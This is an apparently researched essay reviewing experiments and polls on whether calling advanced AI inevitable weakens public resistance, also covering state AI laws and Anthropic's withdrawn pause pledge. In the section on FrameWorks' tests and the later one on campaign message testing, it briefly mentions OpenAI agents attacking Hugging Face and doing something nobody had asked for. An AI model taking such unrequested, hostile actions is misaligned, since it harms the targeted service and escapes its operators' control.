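Researchers disagree mainly about whether expecting an outcome is enough to weaken opposition to it. Kay's work on forecasts and Laurin's on speed limits suggest that it is, yet people in the 2025 experiments objected more to measures that were about to take effect than to measures already in place. Both findings could hold if people doubt that a planned measure will happen. Uhl-Haedicke and her colleagues point out that governments usually debate policies in public before passing them, which makes the policies look negotiable. Opponents sometimes win at that stage, as when planned road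 charges in Edinburgh and New York failed for lack of public support.

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare four groups: people who have heard nothing about a measure, people who think it might happen, people who are sure it will, and people already living with it. The 2012 study lacked the last group, and the 2025 experiments compared only planned measures with existing ones. There is good evidence that opposition falls when a measure takes effect, but much weaker evidence that it falls when people merely become sure the measure is coming.

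### Climate fatalism

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI because it too is a large, gradual problem that no single person or country can solve, and people can become fatalistic about it. The parallel is imperfect because billions of people contribute to climate change through their daily lives, while a few companies are building the most advanced AI.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, distinguish two kinds of efficacy belief. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can do something, such as attend a meeting or give up flying. Response efficacy is the belief that doing it would make a difference. A claim that nothing can stop AI can weaken response efficacy. A worker who believes the claim may know how to join a strike and still doubt that it would achieve anything.

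In correlational studies reviewed by Sinclair and her colleagues, people who believe they can bring about change are consistently more likely to say they will act. This doesn't show that the belief causes the intention. People who already campaign may become more confident because they meet others and win small victories, and people who have no wish to act may find it convenient to think acting is useless.

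Their review also covers pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge how many others share their concern. About 72% of Americans and 85% of people worldwide believe that climate change is happening, but in studies in the United States and elsewhere, people underestimate how much others care. Someone who thinks her friends are indifferent keeps quiet, and her silence makes them think that she is indifferent too. This can happen without anyone thinking that the problem is insoluble, and without preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to express views they do not hold.

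To find out what makes people act, Sinclair and her colleagues randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 short exercises or to a group that did none. Some participants wrote about why a headline on climate change mattered to people they knew. Others took a quiz on public opinion, imagined a future shaped by climate change, wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, or learned how much different actions reduce emissions. The exercises differed in what they changed:

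- Those that stressed the importance of climate change to other people did most to make participants willing to share articles and petitions.
- Those about the future did most to increase their intention to act, whether by driving less or by donating and volunteering.
- Those about the effect of each action reliably convinced participants that the actions had more impact, but did not consistently make them intend to act.

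The third result is a problem for any simple theory that people fail to act because they think action is useless. Participants came to believe that action was more useful, but often this did not make them more willing to act. The exercises about the future, some of which asked people to imagine the bad consequences of failing to act, were as a group the most effective at motivating action. A frightening prospect therefore does not necessarily cause fatalism, at least when people hear that they can still prevent it.

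Sinclair and her colleagues report that none of the 11 exercises tested in an earlier international tournament increased climate action, and several reduced it. Some exercises made people more willing to share information but less likely to act.

Dablander and three colleagues objected that the 2025 tournament measured only what people said they intended to do. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed that they had not measured behaviour but argued that intentions still help predict it, citing reviews that found correlations of 0.43 to 0.51 between the two. At that level, differences in intention account for about 18% to 26% of the differences in behaviour, which is enough to help researchers choose which exercises to test further but leaves most of what people do unexplained.

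The gap between what people say they will do and what they actually do is probably wider for the kinds of action that could slow AI. Sinclair and her colleagues acknowledge that protest and civil disobedience are difficult and carry a risk of prosecution or injury, which could make people less likely to follow through. Signing a petition is easier, so an exercise that persuades people to say they would oppose a data centre may produce many signatures but few demonstrators.

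Both sides also discuss earlier studies of a video that raised efficacy beliefs without increasing real activism. Dablander and his colleagues cited them as an example of the gap between intentions and behaviour. Sinclair and her colleagues replied that the video had not increased intentions either, so the studies showed no such gap. The reply is correct on this point, but it makes the result worse for the theory that greater confidence leads to action, because viewers became more confident without intending to do more or doing more.

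None of this tests the opposite change, in which hopeful people hear that their efforts are useless. Losing confidence might discourage people even if gaining it doesn't motivate them, because they also need time, a reason to care and somebody to organise with before they act. Losing confidence could be enough to stop someone who has all of these, while someone who lacks them will do nothing even if she is confident.

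*Wired to fail?* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a more direct test of this. The experiment concerns the popular idea that people fail to act on climate change because evolution left them poorly equipped for distant, abstract threats. The researchers planned to randomly assign people in spring 2026 to read a text promoting that idea, a text about successful climate campaigns, or an unrelated text. They would then measure fatalism, belief in collective efficacy, support for climate policies, and intentions to act. The abstract gives no results.

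A text that blames inaction on human nature suggests that people could stop climate change but will not. Of the four claims about AI, this most resembles the one Alberto made when he concluded that a slowdown would not happen. The unrelated text provides a baseline for telling whether the pessimistic text discourages people or the hopeful one encourages them. But the experiment measures intentions, so even a clear result would be open to Dablander's objection.

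### Predictions for claims about AI

If an executive tells people that advanced AI is inevitable, each mechanism predicts a different combination of changes:

| Mechanism | Opinion of advanced AI | Resistance | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower efficacy beliefs | Unchanged | Falls | Listeners had thought resistance might work |
| Rationalization | More favourable | Falls if dislike was the motive | Listeners have a lot at stake and see no way out |
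| Misjudging others | Unchanged, but people think fewer others object | Falls | Listeners take the claim to mean that most people accept AI |
| Reactance | Less favourable | Rises | The claim threatens a freedom people value and they see a way out |

If a poll found that people dislike AI as much as ever, that would be evidence against rationalization, but not against the possibility that people have less faith that their opposition can work. Researchers who run experiments on messages about AI need to measure opinions, confidence and action separately to tell the mechanisms apart. They should also ask participants how many other people they think object.

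The effect could depend on what the speaker means by "inevitable". If people believe that nothing could prevent advanced AI, they see no way to avoid it, and Laurin's theory predicts that they will rationalize it. If they are told that people could prevent it but will not, there is an obvious way to avoid it, and the claim could provoke reactance against whoever is refusing to act. The claim that no single company or country could prevent it should reduce people's confidence only in acting alone.

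People are also unlikely to believe such claims completely. They hear executives call AI unstoppable and other experts call for a moratorium, and even the Stanford students only partly accepted odds that supposedly came from their own trustees. Laurin and her colleagues found reactance when belief was partial. But partial belief could also reduce efficacy beliefs below the level a person needs to act, as in the earlier campaign example, so the same person could come to dislike AI more and do less to oppose it.

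Reactance also requires a threat to some freedom, and AI does not forbid anything the way a phone ban does. An employer who orders staff to use an AI tool comes closer to such a threat, as does a government that lets companies build something its citizens have asked it to stop. Reactance could also help the industry, because engineers and users might value AI more if a government tried to restrict it.

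The studies on restrictions involved much smaller stakes than advanced AI. Kay's results suggest that people rationalize more when they have more at stake, which would make someone who expects to lose her job to AI likely to do so. But Laurin and her colleagues warn that people may refuse to rationalize a change that is too sudden or abhorrent, even if it is certain, such as a government deciding whom everyone must marry. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will kill her family may also be unable to see a good side to it.

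If people rationalize an outcome only after it arrives, then talk of inevitability should do little to make them like advanced AI while it remains in the future. Their opinion should improve after AI systems come into use, and because AI arrives one product at a time, this should happen at different times in different places. For example, nurses at a hospital that has just installed an AI system should view it more favourably than they did the week before, while nurses at a hospital still planning to install one should not.

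## What surveys and experiments on AI have found

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests whether calling AI inevitable weakens opposition to it. The most direct test would tell one randomly chosen group that AI cannot be stopped, tell another group nothing, and compare how many people in each support regulation or take action. Researchers have instead tested related messages, such as that AI will create jobs, that its biases are permanent, or that it will arrive soon. When researchers assign these messages at random, they can show what effects the messages caused. The more closely a message resembles the claim that AI cannot be stopped, the more the result reveals about the effect of that claim.

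### Three speeches about AI and jobs

The largest of these experiments took place in the weeks before the American presidential election of November 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech:

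- In the optimistic speech, AI and automation would raise productivity and create better jobs, and the politician promised to promote them.
- In the pessimistic speech, they would destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and the politician promised to protect workers.
- In the balanced speech, either could happen, and the politician promised to promote the technology and protect workers too.

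Respondents then answered whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also choose one of three petitions on the website Change.org that they were willing to sign, each making the same case as one of the speeches. The table gives the percentages among people who read no speech, followed by the change in percentage points among those who read one:

| | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Willing to sign the pessimistic petition |
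|---|---|---|---|
| No speech | 64% | 45% | 17% |
| Optimistic speech | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Balanced speech | +4.0 | −3.5 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Pessimistic speech | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech made more people want politicians to act, but it did not make people noticeably more willing to sign anything. Sinclair and her colleagues found a similar gap in their work on climate change, where some exercises changed what people believed without making them intend to do more. The pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign by 6.7 points among respondents over 65, but Battiston and his colleagues examined many subgroups, and some of the differences they found will have arisen by chance.

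The optimistic speech's effect on demand for intervention is less certain than the pessimistic speech's. Without adjusting for respondents' characteristics, the effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.095). It also came mostly from the United States, where demand fell by 5.7 points. The changes in Germany (−2.4) and Italy (+0.4) were too small to distinguish from zero. Willingness to sign the pessimistic petition also fell by 5.2 points among Americans, with no clear change in the other two countries.

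The question about intervention is also an imperfect measure of resistance because it does not specify what politicians should do, so someone who wants subsidies for AI could answer yes. When respondents chose from a list of policies, all three speeches slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, including the optimistic one, which had slightly reduced support for intervention in general.

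About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3% of all respondents, did. Part of the gap may be due to the survey company, which did not allow a link to Change.org until the end of the questionnaire, when some people had presumably lost interest.

Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to speeches, so they do not know whether any speech changed how many people actually signed. Even if they could have matched them, they would probably have had too few signatures to tell. The optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign by 3 percentage points. If one in fifteen of the people it dissuaded would otherwise have signed, the 2,773 people who read it would have produced about five fewer signatures. A group of that size would produce around 80 signatures, and that number could easily vary by more than five by chance.

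The effects did not last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, demand for intervention no longer differed by which speech they had read. One speech by an invented politician is weak exposure compared with years of interviews with famous executives, so this does not show that the effects of repeated claims about AI would fade as quickly.

### Why optimism is not inevitability

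The optimistic speech is a poor stand-in for industry talk about inevitability, even though the Mechanize founders and others combine optimism with claims that AI is inevitable. The politician in the speech promises to ensure that the march of technology "is not stopped because of misplaced fears", and he would have no reason to promise that if nobody could stop it. All three speeches also contain the sentence "Our response to this challenge will define the character of our nation", which implies that what people do will matter. A reader who believed any of the speeches would have less reason to be a fatalist.

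Optimism and fatalism could both make people less willing to sign a petition, but for different reasons. Suppose two call-centre workers see a petition to protect jobs from AI. One does not sign because she has just heard that AI will give her a more interesting job. The other still expects to lose his job, but does not sign because he has heard that nothing can prevent it. Evidence that AI is hurting workers might change her mind but would not change his, because he already believes it. He would need a reason to think a petition could work.

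Battiston and his colleagues report no measure of whether respondents thought a petition could work, so their results cannot separate these two reasons. Good news about AI cannot fully explain the fall in willingness to sign, because the balanced speech, which described the future as uncertain, reduced it about as much as the optimistic speech did. The optimistic speech mainly reduced signatures for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced speech mainly reduced signatures for the optimistic one. People seem to have turned away from a petition they now found one-sided, and some of them chose to sign nothing. The overall fall came from respondents who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand.

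The experiment is good evidence that a short political message can change what people say they want from politicians, and weaker evidence that it can make them less willing to act. It provides no direct evidence about the effect of claims of inevitability. Researchers could test that effect by adding to the pessimistic speech either that the job losses are certain or that a law could prevent them, and keeping everything else the same.

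### Fatalism about a flaw in AI

One experiment did use a message that its designers called fatalistic, and it made people more likely to reject AI. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, recruited about 500 American adults with management experience. The participants went through these steps:

1. They read a business case about an AI system, either for hiring staff or for deciding who gets a loan. The case ended by disclosing that the system's decisions were unequal between men and women.
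2. They recommended whether the company should adopt the system, and estimated how likely it was to cause a lawsuit or bad publicity.
3. A random third read an article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias and that organisations should therefore avoid it. Another third read an article arguing that a biased algorithm can still be an improvement on more biased people. The rest read no article.
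4. They read the other business case and answered the same questions about it.

The fatalistic article lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations. This modest effect would move a typical manager to about the 39th percentile of managers who had read no article. Those who read the fatalistic article also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. The article comparing algorithms with people raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

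People who think a technology's flaws can't be fixed can therefore be more resistant to it. The managers could refuse to adopt the system, and a manager who thinks a flaw is permanent has a good reason to do so, whereas one who thinks it is temporary might adopt the system and wait for an improvement. By contrast, someone who accepts that AI is inevitable can hold any view of its flaws but believes that refusing it will make no difference.

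The same distinction applies to advanced AI. Someone who believes nobody will ever make superintelligence safe has a stronger reason to want it banned than someone who expects engineers to make it safe. But if she also believes nobody can enforce a ban, she may do nothing to bring one about. If pollsters asked only whether she was hopeful about AI, her answer would not show which belief she held.

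The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of fatalism. The article said that bias was permanent and also argued for avoiding AI, so either argument could have caused the effect. The article also may not have made the managers fatalistic. Cowgill and colleagues asked them to imagine that engineers spent another six months on the problem and to answer the questions again. Managers who had read the fatalistic article were, if anything, slightly more inclined to think the extra work would help, although this result was not reliable. They may have rejected the AI because they feared being sued.

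Learning that the company's existing process was more unequal than the AI raised recommendations by about 0.65 standard deviations among the participants who learned it, a larger effect than either article had. However, those who had read the fatalistic article seemed less likely to use this comparison when they had to click to see it. An argument that makes one conclusion seem obvious may also discourage people from looking at the alternatives. If talk of inevitability works like that, it could stop people from finding out how a treaty would work, as well as from believing that one could succeed.

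### AI that is coming soon, and AI that has arrived

Messages about when AI will arrive resemble inevitability claims more than messages about whether it will be good do. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment that Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, ran in March 2024. They randomly assigned Americans to read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn".

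This result is discouraging for campaigners who hope that short timelines will create support for regulation. It also gives reason to doubt that a single sentence from an executive would have much effect, since people who barely react to the date of a threat might barely react to its certainty either. However, the vignettes varied when AI would arrive and left open whether action could prevent it, so people who read either 2026 or 2060 could still believe that a government might stop it.

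Laurin's work on smoking bans suggests that people rationalize a change when it takes effect. If so, people who have had an AI system in charge of them should become more favourable to it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers for paid tasks and chose at random whether a human manager or an algorithm would assign the tasks. Weeks later, workers who had the "AI boss" held much the same views about using AI in public policy as those who had not.

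This counts slightly against rationalization, but it is not a strong test. The workers could finish the job and never deal with the AI boss again, so they had little to rationalize compared with a worker whose employer installs such a system permanently. They also gave their views on government use of AI, which they might have opposed even after getting used to an algorithm that handed out online tasks.

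Some of the tasks exposed workers to positive or negative material about AI, and this shifted their views significantly. Reading about AI can apparently change people's opinions more than a brief encounter with it, which makes it more plausible that reading claims about inevitability also affects their opinions.

### "AI resignation" among German students

A German study comes closer to the subject of inevitability, but it was not an experiment. In 2024 and 2025, a team from the University of Osnabrück held workshops for students aged 15 to 18 on subjects including social media, data protection and the stories people tell about AI. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) reports that the students repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and doubted that they could influence it. The researchers call this attitude "AI resignation" and attribute it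 partly to public claims that AI is inevitable.

One student had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because AI would probably soon be able to do the job. Another thought that using ChatGPT for schoolwork meant "we're all just getting dumber". Students also tried to limit their screen time with app locks, but usually switched them off. Siebold and his colleagues point out that the students blamed their own lack of self-control more often than the companies that design the apps to hold their attention.

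"AI resignation" covers more than giving up opposition to something one still dislikes. Many of the students enjoyed using AI, and they complained as much about dependence on their phones as about AI. "Digital resignation", an older idea that Siebold and colleagues build on, more closely describes giving up without a change of mind. Draper and Turow introduced it in 2019 to describe people who still want to control their personal data but have stopped trying because they think it is impossible.

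The would-be architect shows why the broader term can be confusing. If he chooses a different career because he expects AI to design buildings, he is accommodating AI, but he might still vote for a party that promised to restrict it. His remark doesn't show whether he thinks such a restriction would work or whether he would want one.

The workshops had no comparison group, so they cannot show that claims of inevitability caused the students' hopelessness. The students might have felt much the same because of climate change, housing costs or exams. Several workshop topics also invited criticism of technology companies, which may have encouraged students to talk about powerlessness. Siebold and his colleagues cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations. This is hard to reconcile with general resignation, though young people can be active on one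 issue and hopeless about another.

Siebold and his colleagues also argue that resignation helps make AI inevitable, because people who keep using systems they distrust make the companies' claims look true. But as with the campaign described earlier, resignation can be self-fulfilling only if resistance would otherwise have worked. They would need evidence that the students would have resisted if they had been more hopeful, and that their resistance would have had some effect. The workshops are more useful as a source of questions for a survey, which could ask a large sample of teenagers whether they expect AI to limit their choices, whether they think anyone could change that, and what they have tried to do about it.

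### FrameWorks' tests of efficacy

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit think tank that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, has measured efficacy beliefs about AI directly. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI Methods Supplement* (2026) describes three online experiments on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant read a short text about AI or no text, then rated statements about three groups that might do something about biased AI:

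- the government, as in "It is realistic to believe that our government can reduce bias in AI"
- companies, as in "I am confident that corporations can reduce bias in AI"
- everyone together, as in "I am optimistic that we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI"

Someone who thinks that companies will never restrain themselves may still believe that a government could restrain them. A single question about whether "people" can do anything would not separate these two beliefs. But all the statements concern bias, and a person who is confident that a law would make hiring software fairer can still think that nobody can prevent superintelligence.

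One of the texts criticised companies for putting profit before the public, another described a better future that people could create together, and a third did both. Comparing their effects on efficacy beliefs could show whether criticism alone makes people feel powerless, but the supplement's graphs do not report those effects. They cover what participants learned about bias and about the role of people in AI. For example, two texts explaining that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results reduced agreement that AI does not need humans by about 4% and 6%.

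The first experiment also included a question on whether existing companies should halt the use and development of AI until an independent assessment had dealt with all concerns. The survey therefore measured both support for resistance and efficacy. Analysing the two together could show whether people who trust the government to act are also more willing to demand a halt, though it could not by itself show which attitude came first.

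The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In interviews and focus groups, people who had said that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. They began to discuss it as a technology that people can control.

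The focus groups involved 36 people in six sessions, and the interviews compared each person's answers before and after reading a text. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the text rather than from two hours of discussion or a wish to please the interviewer. The institute's preliminary survey of 250 people found that such a definition reduced the belief that AI is conscious, but that belief is different from fatalism.

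Encouraging resistance by reassuring people that AI won't take over also has a drawback. They may feel more able to influence AI, but they have one less reason to try. The facts don't support the reassurance either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be conscious to do something nobody had asked for. Telling people both that AI is dangerous and that they can control it might reduce fatalism without removing the motive to act. The climate exercises that imagined a bad future people could still prevent suggest this could work.

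### Testing messages for campaigns

Campaigners design their tests differently from academic experiments because they mostly want to know which messages are persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 all responded well to one argument for safety guardrails. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The argument began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe.

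This is useful evidence that one message can appeal to people with opposing politics. It does not show that the message persuaded anyone to support guardrails, because Engagious does not report how participants compared with people who heard no message. Participants may have turned the dial up because they already agreed. Focus groups are also small, and their members may differ from the voters they are meant to represent.

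*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the American think tank the Institute for Family Studies, used a larger survey of American voters. In it, 36% saw AI as "a big threat", 35% saw it as "concerning", and only 8% found it exciting. The institute also showed voters quotations from well-known people with strong views on AI, removing the names so that voters would judge the words alone. It put the quotations in random order so that none would benefit from always coming first, but it did not choose at random who saw them. The results can therefore show which quotations voters liked, but not what effect any quotation had on their other opinions.

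That difference is especially important for claims of inevitability. People might intensely dislike the statement that nobody can stop AI and still be discouraged by it. In a dial test, they would turn the dial down and the campaigner would conclude that the message had failed, but it would have worked for an executive who wanted to discourage them.

Some experiments have measured support for stopping AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports two studies in which participants who learned about the deceptive use of AI in elections were significantly more likely than the control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use. In one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban. Learning about deception also increased the share who would put safety before innovation.

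This shows that a short text about one harmful use of AI can increase support for stopping it. An experiment on inevitability could use the same question and replace the text about deception with a claim that AI cannot be stopped. If support fell, the researchers would still have to find out whether participants wanted a stop any less, since some people may refuse to support a policy they want because they think it is impossible.

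Battiston and his colleagues describe an experiment by Massimo Anelli and three co-authors, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the tasks the workers did most often in their jobs. The videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The workers still had opinions about how to control AI's effect on their work, so they may not have seen it as beyond anyone's control.

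### Wanting AI slowed and believing it can be slowed

Surveys about slowing AI usually measure whether people want AI development slowed, which is not evidence of whether they think it can be. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that about 71% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported public campaigns to slow AI development, and the same share supported government regulation to slow it. Someone could support such regulation and still think it would fail.

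Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that some of this support was shallow. Only 48.9% of respondents said that AI development was too fast, while 30% said its pace was fine and 18.6% were unsure. So at least 22% of the sample supported campaigns to slow AI without saying that it was moving too fast. Some of them may still have thought a slower pace would be safer. Others probably agreed with whatever statement they read, a common problem with questions that ask people only whether they agree.

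To detect discouragement, a poll would have to ask separately whether people want AI slowed and whether they think anyone could slow it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people want it slowed, and 400 of those 700 think a government could do it. A year later, 700 still want it slowed, but only 200 of them think a government could. A poll that asked only what people wanted would show no change, even though the number who wanted AI slowed and thought a government could do it had halved.

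The question should also name an action, such as a national ban, a treaty or a boycott. Otherwise, two people who both say that AI "can be stopped" may mean different things.

Even a well-designed poll could not show that doubt reduces support, because what people want also affects what they expect, as it did among voters in 2024. Asking the same people repeatedly would help show whether doubt or support changed first, but only random assignment could rule out other explanations.

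Researchers are starting to measure what people do as well as what they support. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment scheduled for June 2026, randomly assigns participants to different videos and information, then measures their support for AI regulation and whether they choose to train in new skills. If a video led more people to sign up for training but didn't change their support for regulation, it would have led more people to adapt to AI without weakening their desire to restrain it.

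## What companies, governments and the public did from 2023 to 2026

Executives, investors and politicians often claimed between 2023 and 2026 that advanced AI was inevitable. Polls of Americans show no clear sign that resistance to AI weakened in that period, as it should have if such claims strongly discourage people. However, AI developers explained several important decisions by saying that their rivals would carry on regardless, and politicians opposed new rules with a similar argument about China.

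### What Americans told pollsters

The best way to detect a fall in opposition is to ask the same question every year, but few pollsters have done this with questions about regulating AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults that comes close, as it was similar to one the polling company Public First had run a year earlier. People mentioned curiosity most often in both years, but it became less common, while worry, anxiety and fear became more common.

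Two years later, most people wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. In it, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount, and 8% too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little". So did 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, though that group included only 84 people.

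In April 2025 Quinnipiac University had found that 69% thought the government was not doing enough, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The lower figure in 2026 is not good evidence that opposition fell, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently and Annenberg's result has a margin of error of 3.5 points. Even one pollster can get a larger difference within weeks. YouGov found in early May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, but found 65% about three weeks later when it asked a similar question.

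In the 2023 survey described earlier, only 49% said AI development was too fast. But different researchers wrote that question, so opposition may have grown less than the figures suggest.

An autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. The two shares add up to about 114%, so at least about 14% of the sample must have held both views, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Some people therefore expect a development that they want to prevent. But they may also think that somebody could prevent it, and the institute does not report asking about that.

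The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that many people remained sceptical about what AI would do to society even as the share of adults using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to 49% in February 2026.

### Data centres and state laws

Most Americans who take a side on having a data centre nearby are against it. Annenberg found that 49% opposed new ones in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them, and 21% were in favour. A few months later, YouGov found 60% against and 24% in favour. Among people who took a side, opposition was almost the same in both polls, at 70% and 71%. YouGov's overall figure for opposition was higher mainly because only about 16% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 30% of Annenberg's.

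Academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres were among those who led the campaign for a slowdown before AI company employees took it up, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But these campaigns are a poor test of whether claims of inevitability discourage people. A resident may believe that nobody can stop advanced AI and still think she can stop a building near her home, and she gets what she wanted even if the company builds it in another county. The polls also measure opinions rather than actions. In the experiment by Battiston and his colleagues, far more people offered to sign a petition than signed one.

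California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Republican leaders in Congress twice tried and failed to add a ban on state AI regulation to must-pass bills. President Trump then ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts these attempts and reports the results of an Institute for Family Studies survey. It found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. In an experiment, Toscano and Stone also described to each voter a congressional candidate whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state laws, but Republican-leaning voters in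 Michigan and Louisiana were much less willing to support them. Toscano and Stone warn readers to be somewhat sceptical of what people say about switching their votes.

The state laws show that opponents of regulation can lose. However, a law that makes companies publish their safety plans does not slow them down much, and a legislator could vote for it while believing that advanced AI is certain to arrive. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. They wrote that this was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They evidently doubted that their own laws were enough, but still thought a catastrophe could be prevented.

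### Altman's reason for starting a laboratory

The clearest example of a builder acting on a claim of inevitability dates from before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. The text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* contains this argument:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
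2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".
3. So Y Combinator might start a project that recruits many of the 50 or so best researchers and gives the technology to the world through a non-profit.

Even if the first step is right, the new laboratory would have to be more careful than Google, have a reasonable chance of winning, and not make Google hurry so much that the risk rose, as in the earlier example of the eleventh company.

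Musk already feared that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Someone with that fear might want a rival laboratory even if he thought governments could stop AI, because he might not expect them to act in time.

A month later, Altman and Musk discussed a public letter on regulation. Altman proposed waiting until the laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. Musk replied, "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Altman therefore thought rules might be useful even though he thought nobody could stop AI. He also expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

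The emails show the reason Altman gave, which polls cannot show for most citizens. But he may have wanted to build AI anyway, so the emails do not show that he would have stayed out if he had thought people could stop it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached a dangerous level of capability. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

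*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, explains that the pledge had never been absolute. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

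Anthropic's main reason for the change in 2026 was the behaviour it expected from rivals. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", in an interview that Futurism quotes. In its post on the new policy, Anthropic also described three other problems:

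- Tests could not clearly show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

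Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which can do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
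| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that Kaplan and his colleagues feared. If two companies made only the second promise, they would be in another stag hunt, since each would have to be careful once the other was, but neither would have to go first.

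Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". No developer had paused for safety while careless rivals carried on, so Anthropic was acting on a prediction about its rivals. The prediction was reasonable, since other companies had strong incentives to continue. But by dropping the pledge, Anthropic gave up the chance to find out whether pausing would persuade any other developer to do the same.

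Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have led others to act. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept, and they already thought it was unlikely to pause. If they are right that a pause was unlikely, the belief about rivals changed Anthropic's promises more than its likely actions.

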